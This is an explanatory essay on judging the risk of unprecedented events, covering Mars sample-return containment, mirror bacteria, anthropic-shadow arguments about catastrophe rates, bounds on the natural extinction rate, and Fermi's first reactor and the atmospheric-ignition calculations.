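Some Martian meteorites reach Earth much sooner after ejection than those in the collections did. Modelling cited by the committee suggests that about 1 per cent of the material ejected from Mars reaches Earth within 16,000 years, and 0.01 per cent within a century, so at most one arrival in 100 has taken less than a century. At five Martian meteorites a year, that is up to one such arrival every 20 years on average, or 50,000 in a million years. Zubrin's side can reasonably reply that this is a great deal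 of exposure, even if most meteorites arrive sterile.

That reply still assumes that Martian microbes, if there are any, can survive the launch and a shorter trip. The committee wrote that nobody could determine, from current knowledge, whether living Martian organisms had ever reached Earth. The millions of harmless meteorites are evidence about organisms that travel in a sealed tube only if some of those meteorites carried living organisms to Earth.

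Better evidence of microbial survival would therefore make it more plausible that a Mars sample contains a living microbe, but also that similar microbes have already reached Earth by meteorite. In experiments described in the Bulletin, Michael Daly and colleagues exposed microbes to radiation, drying and deep cold together, as they would experience them inside a meteorite. One unusually hardy bacterium, *Deinococcus radiodurans*, repaired its DNA five times better after this combination than after radiation alone. Daly's team estimated that such organisms might survive for hundreds of millions of years buried on Mars.

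Meteorites are also a biased sample of Martian material. Only rock strong enough to survive a violent impact leaves the planet, while a rover can collect loose soil, dust or soft sediment. Microbes living in those materials may never have had a natural route to Earth, no matter how much solid rock has arrived.

The remaining problem is that a past disaster might have gone unnoticed. The committee found no sign of harm from Martian meteorites in the modern era, but could not exclude harm in the distant past. If an invading microbe killed off many species a hundred million years ago, the fossil record might look the same as for any other extinction.

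About 1,000 Martian meteorites larger than half a kilogram have fallen in the past 200 years without causing harm. If each was as likely to cause a disaster as a spacecraft's samples, the formula for a clean record puts the risk from one mission below 3 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If only the meteorites that reached Earth quickly count, and there were ten of them, the upper limit rises to about one in four. If none of the meteorites carried anything alive, the record sets no upper limit on the risk.

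An earlier committee reached a similar view in the National Academies' *Safe on Mars* (2002), a report on astronaut safety. Some people had argued that laboratories handle Martian meteorites without special precautions and nobody has found anything hazardous in them. The committee replied that the meteorite data were not appropriate for an argument about biological hazards on Mars.

### Low, but not demonstrably zero

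There are reasons besides the meteorites to think the danger from a Mars sample is small. In *Mars Sample Return* (1997), the National Research Council based its estimate on what biologists know about microbes on Earth. Serious harm would require a series of unlikely events: the sample would have to contain a living organism, and that organism would have to escape, grow on Earth and then do serious damage.

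Few of Earth's microbes cause disease. To infect an animal, a microbe usually has to attach to particular molecules on its cells and get past defences that evolved against other microbes. Martian microbes would have evolved without animals to infect, and the committee called the chance that they had developed this ability "vanishingly small". Viruses were even less of a concern, because they depend on the biology of their hosts.

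An ecological disaster also seemed unlikely. Microbes on Earth already consume almost every substance that could give them energy, and millions of years of competition have adapted them to their surroundings. Microbes bred in laboratories to break down pollutants usually fail outdoors because local microbes outcompete them. Microbes from Mars would face the same competition.

The 1997 committee nevertheless recommended keeping samples in strict isolation until tests showed they were safe, because its assessment was very uncertain and the consequences might be serious. The 2009 committee agreed. By then, researchers had found more evidence that Mars might once have been habitable and more microbes on Earth that live in extreme conditions. They had also found that some harmless bacteria at hot springs on the sea floor were closely related to bacteria that cause disease in humans. But none of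 the microbes from extreme environments had turned out to infect people.

In 2009 the National Research Council called the risk low but "not demonstrably zero", and said it recommended strict containment as a deliberate precaution, not because it expected anything dangerous. This standard is hard to apply consistently, since almost no activity has a demonstrably zero risk. A stronger reason for containment is that it costs little compared with the harm an escape might do. But deciding how much to spend on containment requires an estimate of the risk, and neither committee gave a number.

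The 1997 committee also warned against relaxing the rules if the first samples proved sterile. Later missions would probably go to places where life was more likely, so the early samples' clean record would not carry over to later samples.

### What has been decided

NASA and the European Space Agency had planned to bring to Earth the samples Perseverance has been gathering since 2021. The expected cost rose to $11 billion, and in 2025 the Trump administration's budget request called for cancelling the mission. In January 2026, the report accompanying Congress's spending bill said that the agreement "does not support" the existing programme, as Live Science reported in *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*. The objection was to the cost, so the scientific question about containment is unchanged.

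According to Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, an internal NASA team will start looking in January 2027 for cheaper ways to return the samples and should make recommendations by the end of that year. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, in 2028 and return samples in 2031.

Japan launched a mission to Phobos, one of Mars's two moons, on 19 October 2026. The spacecraft could become the first to return to Earth from the Martian system (Dinner, 2026, *Japan launches historic MMX sample-return mission to Mars' moon Phobos (video)*). Debris from impacts on Mars falls on Phobos, so the samples might contain Martian material too. The comparison with meteorites works much better for these samples.

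A reader named Walker explains the reasoning in a comment on David's article. He says the Martian meteorites found on Earth left Mars at least 700,000 years ago, but material in the top few centimetres of Phobos has received far more sterilising radiation than they did. Microbes that could survive on the surface of Phobos should therefore have survived inside some of the meteorites. If microbes cannot survive on Phobos or in the meteorites, the samples from Phobos are sterile. Both possibilities are reassuring, so we don't need to know which is true.

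The reasoning depends on collecting only shallow material, and it does not extend to Mars itself. Walker quotes the National Academies' *Planetary Protection Classification of Sample Return Missions from the Martian Moons* (2019), which excludes missions to Mars from its recommendations because their samples might come from ground too weak to survive being blasted into space. Any Martian material on Phobos has already survived that process.

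### A standard for added harm

The argument about Phobos shows that a mission adds little to what nature already does. *Infecting Other Worlds* (Greenberg and Tufts, American Scientist, 2001) had proposed a general rule of this kind. It addressed the opposite danger, that spacecraft might carry microbes from Earth to other worlds, particularly Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice.

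Under their *natural contamination standard*, a mission does no harm if it is much less likely to infect another world than natural processes are. Suppose meteorites have a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying living microbes from Earth to some moon over a certain period, and all the spacecraft launched in that period together have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The spacecraft raise the total risk by about 1 per cent. The increase is the same whether the microbes would be harmless there or would destroy everything alive.

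To prove safety, someone would have to show that living microbes had reached the moon many times without causing a disaster, and that a disaster would have been visible. Greenberg and Tufts's standard only requires comparing two chances of infection, so it can work even where nobody knows what an infection would do.

The two chances must still refer to the same outcome over the same period. A meteorite might leave microbes frozen on Europa's surface, for example, while a probe that melted through the ice would carry them directly into the ocean. And if nature would infect Europa once in ten million years, a spacecraft that did so this century would cause the damage millions of years earlier, which would itself be a harm.

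Greenberg and Tufts offered their standard as an alternative to a limit they considered arbitrary. In the early 1960s, Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman wanted a 99.9 per cent chance of studying any Martian life before spacecraft contaminated the planet. They calculated that the probability of a living organism remaining on each lander should therefore be at most 1 in 10,000. The international Committee on Space Research adopted this limit in 1964.

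In 2000, the National Research Council recommended the same number for Europa, this time as the maximum probability that a mission would contaminate the ocean. Its report cited the 1964 decision. According to Greenberg and Tufts, several committee members, including the chair, said that the figure was a compromise between their subjective judgements and that they had added the citation later to make it look objective.

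Another committee reconsidered the limit in the National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012). It found no recorded reason for the figure of 1 in 10,000 and could not supply one. It said a standard based on meteorites would not be arbitrary, but feared that such a standard might rule out exploring the icy moons, where meteorites from Earth may be extremely rare. The committee kept the old figure, partly because earlier missions had shown that engineers could meet it. One mission per decade for 1,000 years, each at the limit, would give a total chance of contamination of about 1 per cent.

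We could apply Greenberg and Tufts's standard in reverse to Mars samples, by asking whether a mission is much less likely than meteorites to release living Martian organisms on Earth. A mission with good containment might meet that standard, but only if meteorites sometimes deliver living organisms. If they never do, any chance of an escape exceeds the natural risk, and the standard cannot justify it.

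### Colder than anything in nature

Some experiments have no natural counterpart. Physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy cooled a 400-kilogram copper vessel with a volume of one cubic metre to 6 millikelvin, six thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, and kept it there for more than 15 days. They were preparing CUORE, an experiment to look for a rare form of radioactive decay. In *Cool risks outside the envelope of nature*, Anders Sandberg, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, used the cooling to ask how we should think about stepping into entirely new conditions.

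As far as anyone knows, nothing so large has ever been that cold naturally. The radiation that fills space has a temperature of about 3 kelvin, 500 times higher, and the universe was hotter in the past. Since 1995, physicists have cooled small clouds of atoms even further, to around a ten-millionth of a degree. These experiments provide a short artificial record, but only for tiny amounts of matter, so they would not have revealed an unknown effect that requires a large cold mass.

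No theory suggests that cooling copper is dangerous, either. Critics of colliders could cite published papers on how strangelets or black holes might cause a disaster. Sandberg could only invent possibilities, such as matter changing into a new form below a certain temperature, and the number of those is unlimited.

He was nevertheless slightly concerned by the apparent absence of alien civilisations. Intelligent life may almost never evolve, there may be aliens we have not noticed, or civilisations may arise fairly often and something reliably destroys them. Sandberg thought nobody could reasonably give this last possibility a probability below 1 per cent. Advanced civilisations probably all explore conditions that do not occur in nature, so one of those experiments might be what destroys them.

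Sandberg gave no figure for the risk from CUORE itself. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something reliably destroys civilisations, a 1 per cent chance that it would be an experiment of this general kind, and a one-in-a-million chance that cooling a cubic metre of copper is the experiment that does it. The risk is then 1 in 10 billion. With Sandberg's count of seven billion people, that is 0.7 expected deaths, which seems high for an experiment of this sort.

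Only the first of these three numbers is even loosely based on evidence. The absence of aliens is a reason to worry a little about everything new, but no more about low temperatures than about any other novelty, so it cannot help us choose which experiments to avoid.

Sandberg thought we should discuss openly whether we were willing to accept risks that nobody could define, rather than avoid everything unprecedented. A ban would be unreasonable and impractical, since most events are new in some respect and do not end in disaster, and much of human activity consists of trying new things. Theoretical study would not help much, because no evidence limits the scenarios that people could study.

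One reader of Sandberg's essay suggested judging such experiments in bulk. The reader guessed that a million of them might carry a total risk of perhaps 0.1 per cent, and thought it would be better to delay them until people could perform them somewhere more expendable, such as Mars. That is a risk of one in a billion per experiment, or seven expected deaths. The reader thought this was enough reason not to run CUORE, but not enough to spend much effort fighting physicists who wanted to. The per-experiment figure is no better supported than the guess it was calculated from.

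Sandberg's more practical concern was that precaution usually starts when somebody has a specific worry. He knew of nobody else who had worried about CUORE, and suspected that most big new disasters would escape scrutiny for the same reason.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria also lack a natural record, but in this case scientists have a specific reason to worry. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins mainly from one form and its DNA from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one or found one in nature.

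In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous and recommended that nobody create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of these scientists had themselves worked towards making mirror cells.

Their concern follows from well-established biology. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses and other organisms that keep bacteria in check also depend on molecular shape. Both might largely fail to recognise or attack a mirror bacterium. Animals, plants and ecosystems have never been exposed to one, so their success against ordinary bacteria is poor evidence that they could cope with mirror bacteria.

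The 1997 committee's argument about Martian microbes is less reassuring for mirror bacteria. It relied on the difficulty of overcoming defences that evolved on Earth, but a mirror bacterium might not trigger those defences. In 1999, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg noted that unfamiliarity could help or harm us even with microbes from Mars, because they would not be adapted to live in us but our immune systems would not be equipped to deal with them. He called this "a conceptual impasse" in a passage that Walker quotes beneath David's article.

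Scientists can resolve part of that impasse for mirror bacteria because they know which molecules the bacteria would contain. They can test how immune cells and enzymes respond to individual mirror molecules without making anything that could reproduce. They are less certain how fast a mirror bacterium would spread or whether it would find enough food, since many natural nutrients have the wrong form for it. Much of the discussion since 2024 has been about where research should stop, because mirror molecules that cannot reproduce may be useful as medicines and do not carry the same danger.

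## Does our own survival count as evidence of safety?

Some disasters, such as vacuum decay reaching the Earth, would leave nobody to notice them. An *observation selection effect* is a distortion that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Researchers disagree about whether it makes our own survival useless as evidence of safety.

### Two kinds of universe

Suppose the universe is one of two kinds, and we consider them equally likely. In the safe kind, every planet survives. In the dangerous kind, a natural disaster destroys 90 per cent of planets before anyone on them can study the past. We find the Earth intact.

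Our survival had a 100 per cent chance in the safe universe and a 10 per cent chance in the dangerous one. If we treat it as ordinary evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of safety by ten, from even to ten to one, and we should be about 91 per cent sure that the universe is safe.

Someone might object that people always find their planet intact, whichever universe they live in. The chance of seeing this evidence is then 100 per cent in both cases, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. By this reasoning, even four billion years of survival are not evidence of safety.

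The online essay *Anthropics made easy?* uses the Cold War to explain what is wrong with this reasoning. Given that we are discussing whether humanity survived the Cold War, the chance that it did is 100%, however dangerous the Cold War was. But Bayes' rule uses the chance that we would be having this discussion given that the Cold War was dangerous, which is lower than if it was safe.

Survival can still be weak evidence. The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines taking up chainsaw juggling and declaring it safe after a few months without an accident. If juggling chainsaws killed one juggler in 100 every weekend, 89 per cent would still be alive after 12 weekends. Surviving that long should therefore barely change our minds about a hobby we already had good reason to think dangerous.

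### The date of the Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the Earth's survival did not seem to rule out even vacuum decay that destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because we could only find ourselves in a region that had escaped. They therefore looked for something survivors could observe that would differ depending on whether their universe was dangerous or safe.

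They chose the age of the universe when the Earth formed. If disasters strike every region at a constant rate, the later a planet forms, the longer its region must escape disaster. If that rate is high, most observers should therefore live on planets that formed early.

Tegmark and Bostrom started with a simulation-based estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t after the Big Bang. They multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters, to find when observers' planets would typically have formed. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, observers would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding that their planet formed as late as the Earth did, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were less than 1.1 billion years, the chance would be below 0.1 per cent. They concluded that such disasters happen at most about once per billion years.

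Tegmark and Bostrom applied this to accelerators using the Brookhaven review, which they took to show that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. They divided one in a billion by 1,000 to get an upper bound of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators, which they called "reassuringly small".

### Kent's reply

Kent responded in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument contained a fundamental error. Most disasters can destroy a planet only after it has formed, so the time before its formation should not count.

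Suppose asteroids sterilise a planet once every billion years on average, and observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve. A planet then has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting long enough, whether it formed five or nine billion years after the Big Bang. The Earth's late formation is therefore no evidence about how often asteroids strike.

The same is true of most of the other disasters on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. A black hole or strangelet that arrived before the solar system formed would probably not have stayed nearby. A supernova cannot sterilise a planet that has not formed, and hostile robots would be more likely to colonise existing planets than to wait billions of years for new ones.

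Vacuum decay is different because it would also prevent new planets from forming. The later planet in the example could form only if its region of space survived for an extra four billion years, and the chance of that is only about 2 per cent. The limit of one disaster per billion years therefore still holds for vacuum decay, despite Kent's objection.

Tegmark and Bostrom had another argument for strangelets and black holes that does not use the date of the Earth's formation. No other planet in the solar system has turned into strange matter or a black hole, which gives a limit on how often nature causes such disasters. Applying that limit to accelerators still requires knowing how much more often nature would cause them than accelerators would.

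Kent objected to this step too. The Brookhaven reviewers had acknowledged that, under sufficiently conservative assumptions, their evidence showed only that the accelerator risk was less than a tenth of the natural risk. That would raise the bound from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. The reviewers thought these assumptions unlikely, but nobody had shown that the chance that the assumptions were correct was much smaller than 10⁻¹².

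Nor did Kent find 10⁻¹² reassuring, since it is 1,000 times the limit he had derived from radiation standards.

The bound for vacuum decay is much stronger than 10⁻¹², because the factor of 1,000 greatly understates how often such collisions happen naturally. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit implies a risk below about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ per year, even with the lower count of natural collisions, which is for nuclei as heavy as gold.

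However, figures this small are reliable only if the argument behind them is sound. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument appeared in *Nature*, but publication in a leading journal doesn't guarantee that an argument is sound.

### The anthropic shadow

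Observation selection could also distort the record of disasters that people sometimes survive. Ćirković first made this argument in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed it.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in any million-year period, and our ancestors would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have an eruption, and life that can produce observers survives on 50 of those. It also survives on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, so the true chance of 50 per cent is 5.5 times the rate found among survivors.

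In general, if P is the chance of a disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it,

true chance ÷ chance that a survivor's record contains the disaster = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates from the historical record for a disaster that would certainly have wiped us out. They called the range of events that we could not find in our past the *anthropic shadow*, and criticised Hut and Rees for ignoring it in their work on vacuum decay.

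They thought the shadow might also affect the record of impact craters. Earth has no recent crater from an asteroid 100 kilometres across, but we would not be here if it did. The effect is smaller when scientists can look elsewhere for evidence, for example by searching for asteroids with telescopes or counting supernovae in other galaxies.

### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that we can estimate the rate of disasters from the historical record without correcting for our own survival. He agreed that survivors should expect to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But that expectation assumes the rate is already known, and we are trying to estimate it from the record.

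Suppose a species has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption, as in the example, and finds two eruptions in the last 22 periods, which is 1 in 11. Should it believe that the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 11, or that the chance is 1 in 2 and the record is misleading?

- At a rate of 1 in 2, only about two species in a million would survive 22 periods. At 1 in 11, about 15 per cent would. Survival alone therefore favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1.
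- Among species that do survive, a record of two eruptions is about 15 times as likely at the higher rate.

Together, the two effects make the lower rate about 5,000 times better supported. The ratio would be the same for a coin that had landed heads twice in 22 tosses, with nobody's life depending on the result. Thomas argued that believers in the anthropic shadow consider the second effect but neglect the first.

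Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters leads to the same conclusion. If a disaster has a chance α of happening in each of N periods and a chance β of being fatal, the probability of surviving with k disasters in the record is proportional to

α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k.

The last factor is the same for every value of α, so it does not affect which rate best fits the record. The figure of 5.5 correctly describes how survivors' records differ from the true rate, but survivors should not use it to correct their own record.

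### Where the disagreement remains

There is a more careful argument for treating survival as guaranteed. Suppose each universe in the example has 1,000 planets, so all 1,000 survive in the safe universe and about 100 survive in the dangerous one. A woman knows that she lives on one of the surviving planets but not which one. In the safe universe, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on Earth. In the dangerous universe, Earth has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving, and if it does, she has a 1 in 100 chance of being there, so her overall chance of being on Earth is also 1 in 1,000. Learning that she lives on Earth therefore doesn't help her decide which universe she is in.

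Thomas rejected this kind of starting point. He argued that in normal situations, our confidence that something will happen should match its known chance, regardless of what we would believe if we had no idea who or where we were. Otherwise, our ordinary beliefs about a coin toss could depend on how many people would exist as a result of it.

Thomas also imagined Jill, who lives on Mars and faces no risk from eruptions on Earth. She would have been alive to see a fatal eruption on Earth, so she can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same facts about its history. Thomas saw no reason for Jack to reach a different conclusion just because he lives there.

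Thomas acknowledged that his starting point was controversial. But his approach has the advantage of treating disasters like any other chance event, while the alternative makes the strength of the evidence depend on how many observers there are elsewhere.

Counting our survival as evidence makes little practical difference for vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which does not count it, gives an average time between disasters of at least 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence. Thomas used survival directly and got at least 4.5 billion years.

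### 200,000 years of human survival

The same reasoning can put an upper bound on the total risk of human extinction from natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high the annual risk could be without making our survival so far very surprising. They assumed a constant risk and used the same arithmetic as for a clean record of collisions, with years in place of collisions.

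The table gives the annual risk at which the chance of surviving the whole period would have been 1 in 10, and the higher annual risk at which it would have been 1 in a million.

| Starting point | Years survived | Risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of survival | Risk that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
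| Modern humans, from an older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered it almost certain that the annual risk was below 1 in 14,000, and likely that it was below 1 in 87,000. The figures for the whole genus are lower, but they rely on the assumption that earlier human species faced risks similar to ours.

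They then tested whether observation selection could have misled them. Perhaps humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, so anyone able to estimate the risk would have a long history behind them. In the simplest of their four models, the ability to estimate the risk is equally likely to appear in any year. Even if that ability would normally take billions of years to appear, the limits on the risk rise by less than a factor of two.

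The effect is so small because survivors in a very dangerous world would usually have developed science early. If species lasted 1,000 years on average and science normally took a million years to appear, the few species that developed science before dying out would typically do so after about 1,000 years. Our species had already survived for about 200,000 years.

In two other models, science becomes more likely over time or requires several steps. These usually give similar results, unless they make an early start almost impossible. In the fourth model, science always takes a fixed time. If that time is nearly 200,000 years, every species that develops science has a long history, and the method yields almost no evidence about the risk.

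Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found such a rigid timetable implausible. Some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thought the correction was unnecessary even with a fixed timetable, because our ancestors still had to survive the long wait. He therefore accepted the original limits.

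Species whose survival was not necessary for ours also provide evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures are consistent with the limits for modern humans.

Other species can also help show whether we had a lucky escape. Ćirković and colleagues mentioned the Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which might have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that most of our close ape relatives show no sign of a population collapse at that time, and that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. If Toba had nearly wiped us out, we would expect more damage to other species.

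### Risks our ancestors did not face

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. Modern travel, for example, might make a natural disease more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or at least 870 using the lowest limit, for such a disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year.

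The record places no such limit on the risk from new technology. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest limit on the natural risk. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an illustration, but we cannot show that it is too high by citing our survival through 200,000 years without nuclear weapons.

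The relevant record for a new danger starts when the danger does. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the annual chance of such use had been constant, those 81 years would put it below about 1 in 27, with 95 per cent confidence. A technology that nobody has yet used has no record, so we can't use one to limit our estimate of its risk.

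## What does understanding the mechanism add?

Even when a process has never been run, people may understand its separate steps well enough to predict what it will do. On 2 December 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. Nobody had ever seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, but the physicists had predicted the size the reactor needed to be to within about one layer of bricks, and they had good reason to expect the reaction to grow slowly enough to control.

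### The first reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team built a "pile" of about 40,000 graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium. Reed (2020) explains in *Piles of piles*, a survey of early reactors, that graphite slows the neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far more likely to split the rare form of uranium that keeps the reaction going. Many neutrons still never split a nucleus, because other nuclei absorb them or they escape through the pile's surface.

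The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation. If k is 0.9, 1,000 neutrons lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.1, they lead to 1,100, then 1,210, and the reaction grows until something stops it. Each new layer of the pile raised k because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a larger pile.

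An onlooker who knew none of this could have used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of a runaway reaction at the next layer. After 15 layers without one, the estimate would have been (0 + 1) / (15 + 2), or 1 in 17, and after 56 it would have been 1 in 58. The onlooker would have grown steadily more confident that the next layer was safe as the pile approached the point where it could sustain a reaction. By the 57th layer it was past that point, and only strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction from starting.

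The rule treats the layers as repeated trials of the same thing, like coin tosses. But every layer changed the pile, and someone who understood k would have known that the earlier layers were no guide to the later ones.

### Predicting the critical layer

Uranium releases a few neutrons without any outside help, and Fermi's team used them to measure how close the pile was to sustaining a reaction. While k is below 1, each of these neutrons starts a chain that contains, on average,

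1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons in all. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The neutron count therefore rises without limit as k approaches 1. It is hard to tell from a steeply rising curve where it will become infinite. But 1 divided by the count falls towards zero, and anyone can extend a falling line until it reaches the axis.

Fermi made one adjustment, which Fermi (1952) describes in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report that the US government later declassified. If k would be exactly 1 in an infinitely large pile, the count at the centre of a finite one grows with the square of its radius. Fermi therefore divided the square of the radius by the count, so that this ratio would stay constant in such a pile. A falling ratio showed that the materials were good enough to sustain a reaction, and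 the ratio would reach zero at the critical size. As the pile was not a perfect sphere, he worked out an effective radius for each stage of building. These are some of his results:

| Layers completed | Neutron activity at the centre (counts per minute) | Effective radius (cm) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 |
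| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 |

Between layers 51 and 54, the last column fell by 15.5, or about 5.2 per layer. At that rate the remaining 9.5 would disappear in a little under two layers, so the pile would become critical at about the 56th layer. A straight line through the figures for layers 36 and 45 would have reached zero at the 53rd. That earlier forecast erred on the safe side because it would have warned the team too soon.

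The team took these readings by leaving a piece of indium foil near the centre overnight and measuring its radioactivity the next morning. Well before the critical layer, they put cadmium strips into slots in the pile and took them out once a day to check progress. Any one strip was enough to prevent a chain reaction. They stopped building at the 57th layer, where k was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out.

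The team could not have predicted the right layer from theory alone. They had already tested the materials in smaller piles and calculated what k would be in an infinitely large one. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, the calculated values were 1.07 for uranium metal and 1.03 to 1.04 for uranium oxide. The team worried that k might still be too low, so they built the pile inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth that would let them pump out the air if necessary. But the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had required.

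Fermi concluded that the smaller tests had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is small, but it is at least five times the 0.0006 by which k exceeded 1 in the finished pile. If the team had built the whole planned sphere before measuring anything, k would have been much further above 1. Their understanding of the mechanism was most useful for deciding what to measure during construction.

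### Why the reaction was slow

We can know where a reaction will begin without knowing how fast it will grow. In a graphite pile, a neutron typically lasts about a thousandth of a second. If fission released all its neutrons at once, there would be about 1,000 generations per second, and at a k of 1.0006 the reaction would grow by a factor of 1.0006¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8, every second. Unchecked, it would grow by a factor of more than a million billion in a minute.

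Fermi's pile took about a minute to double. The difference comes from *delayed neutrons*, which emerge from the fragments of a split nucleus rather than from the split itself. They make up only about 0.65 per cent of the total, but they appear about 13 seconds later on average. This raises the average time between generations from 0.001 seconds to about

0.001 + (0.0065 × 13) ≈ 0.086 seconds.

At that pace, a reaction with a k of 1.0006 doubles in about 100 seconds, roughly what Fermi saw. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), a technical review, notes that the delay is long enough for operators to control a reactor.

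The delayed neutrons limit the speed only while the reaction cannot grow without them. Above a k of about 1.0065, the neutrons that appear immediately are enough to keep it growing. At a k of 1.01, the reaction rate in the same pile would double about five times a second, too fast for anyone to stop it by pushing in a rod by hand. Someone who had only watched the reaction grow slowly at 1.0006 would have had no reason to expect this change.

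Fermi could therefore run the pile by hand. With one control strip a centimetre out from the position that held the reaction steady, the reaction took hours to rise substantially. He added automatic safety rods anyway. In his account, published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled that "no fuses burned, no lights flashed". The pile ran for 28 minutes that afternoon and reached half a watt.

### Igniting the atmosphere

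The reactor team could approach the danger one layer at a time, whereas the designers of the atomic bomb had to rely on a calculation because they could not ignite a small part of the atmosphere to see whether the reaction would spread.

Two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy. In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for this reaction to spread. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He told this story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

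A fire spreads through the air only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy quickly as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared these gains and losses in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Bethe, however, remembered Konopinski's calculations as having settled the matter before the test.

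Where they lacked data, the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed a reaction nearly every time two nuclei collided with enough energy. That was about 16 times the highest rate experimenters had found when firing neutrons at nitrogen. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

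At the most extreme temperatures, the energy losses were only a few times greater than the gains. But reaching those temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, the radiation would carry off extra energy through collisions with electrons, and the reaction would stop.

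Konopinski and colleagues recommended further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. They mentioned a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They also mentioned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more confident. He put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would replace at most one part in 10²⁶ of the energy lost as radiation. A star can keep its reactions going because it is so large that radiation takes a very long time to escape.

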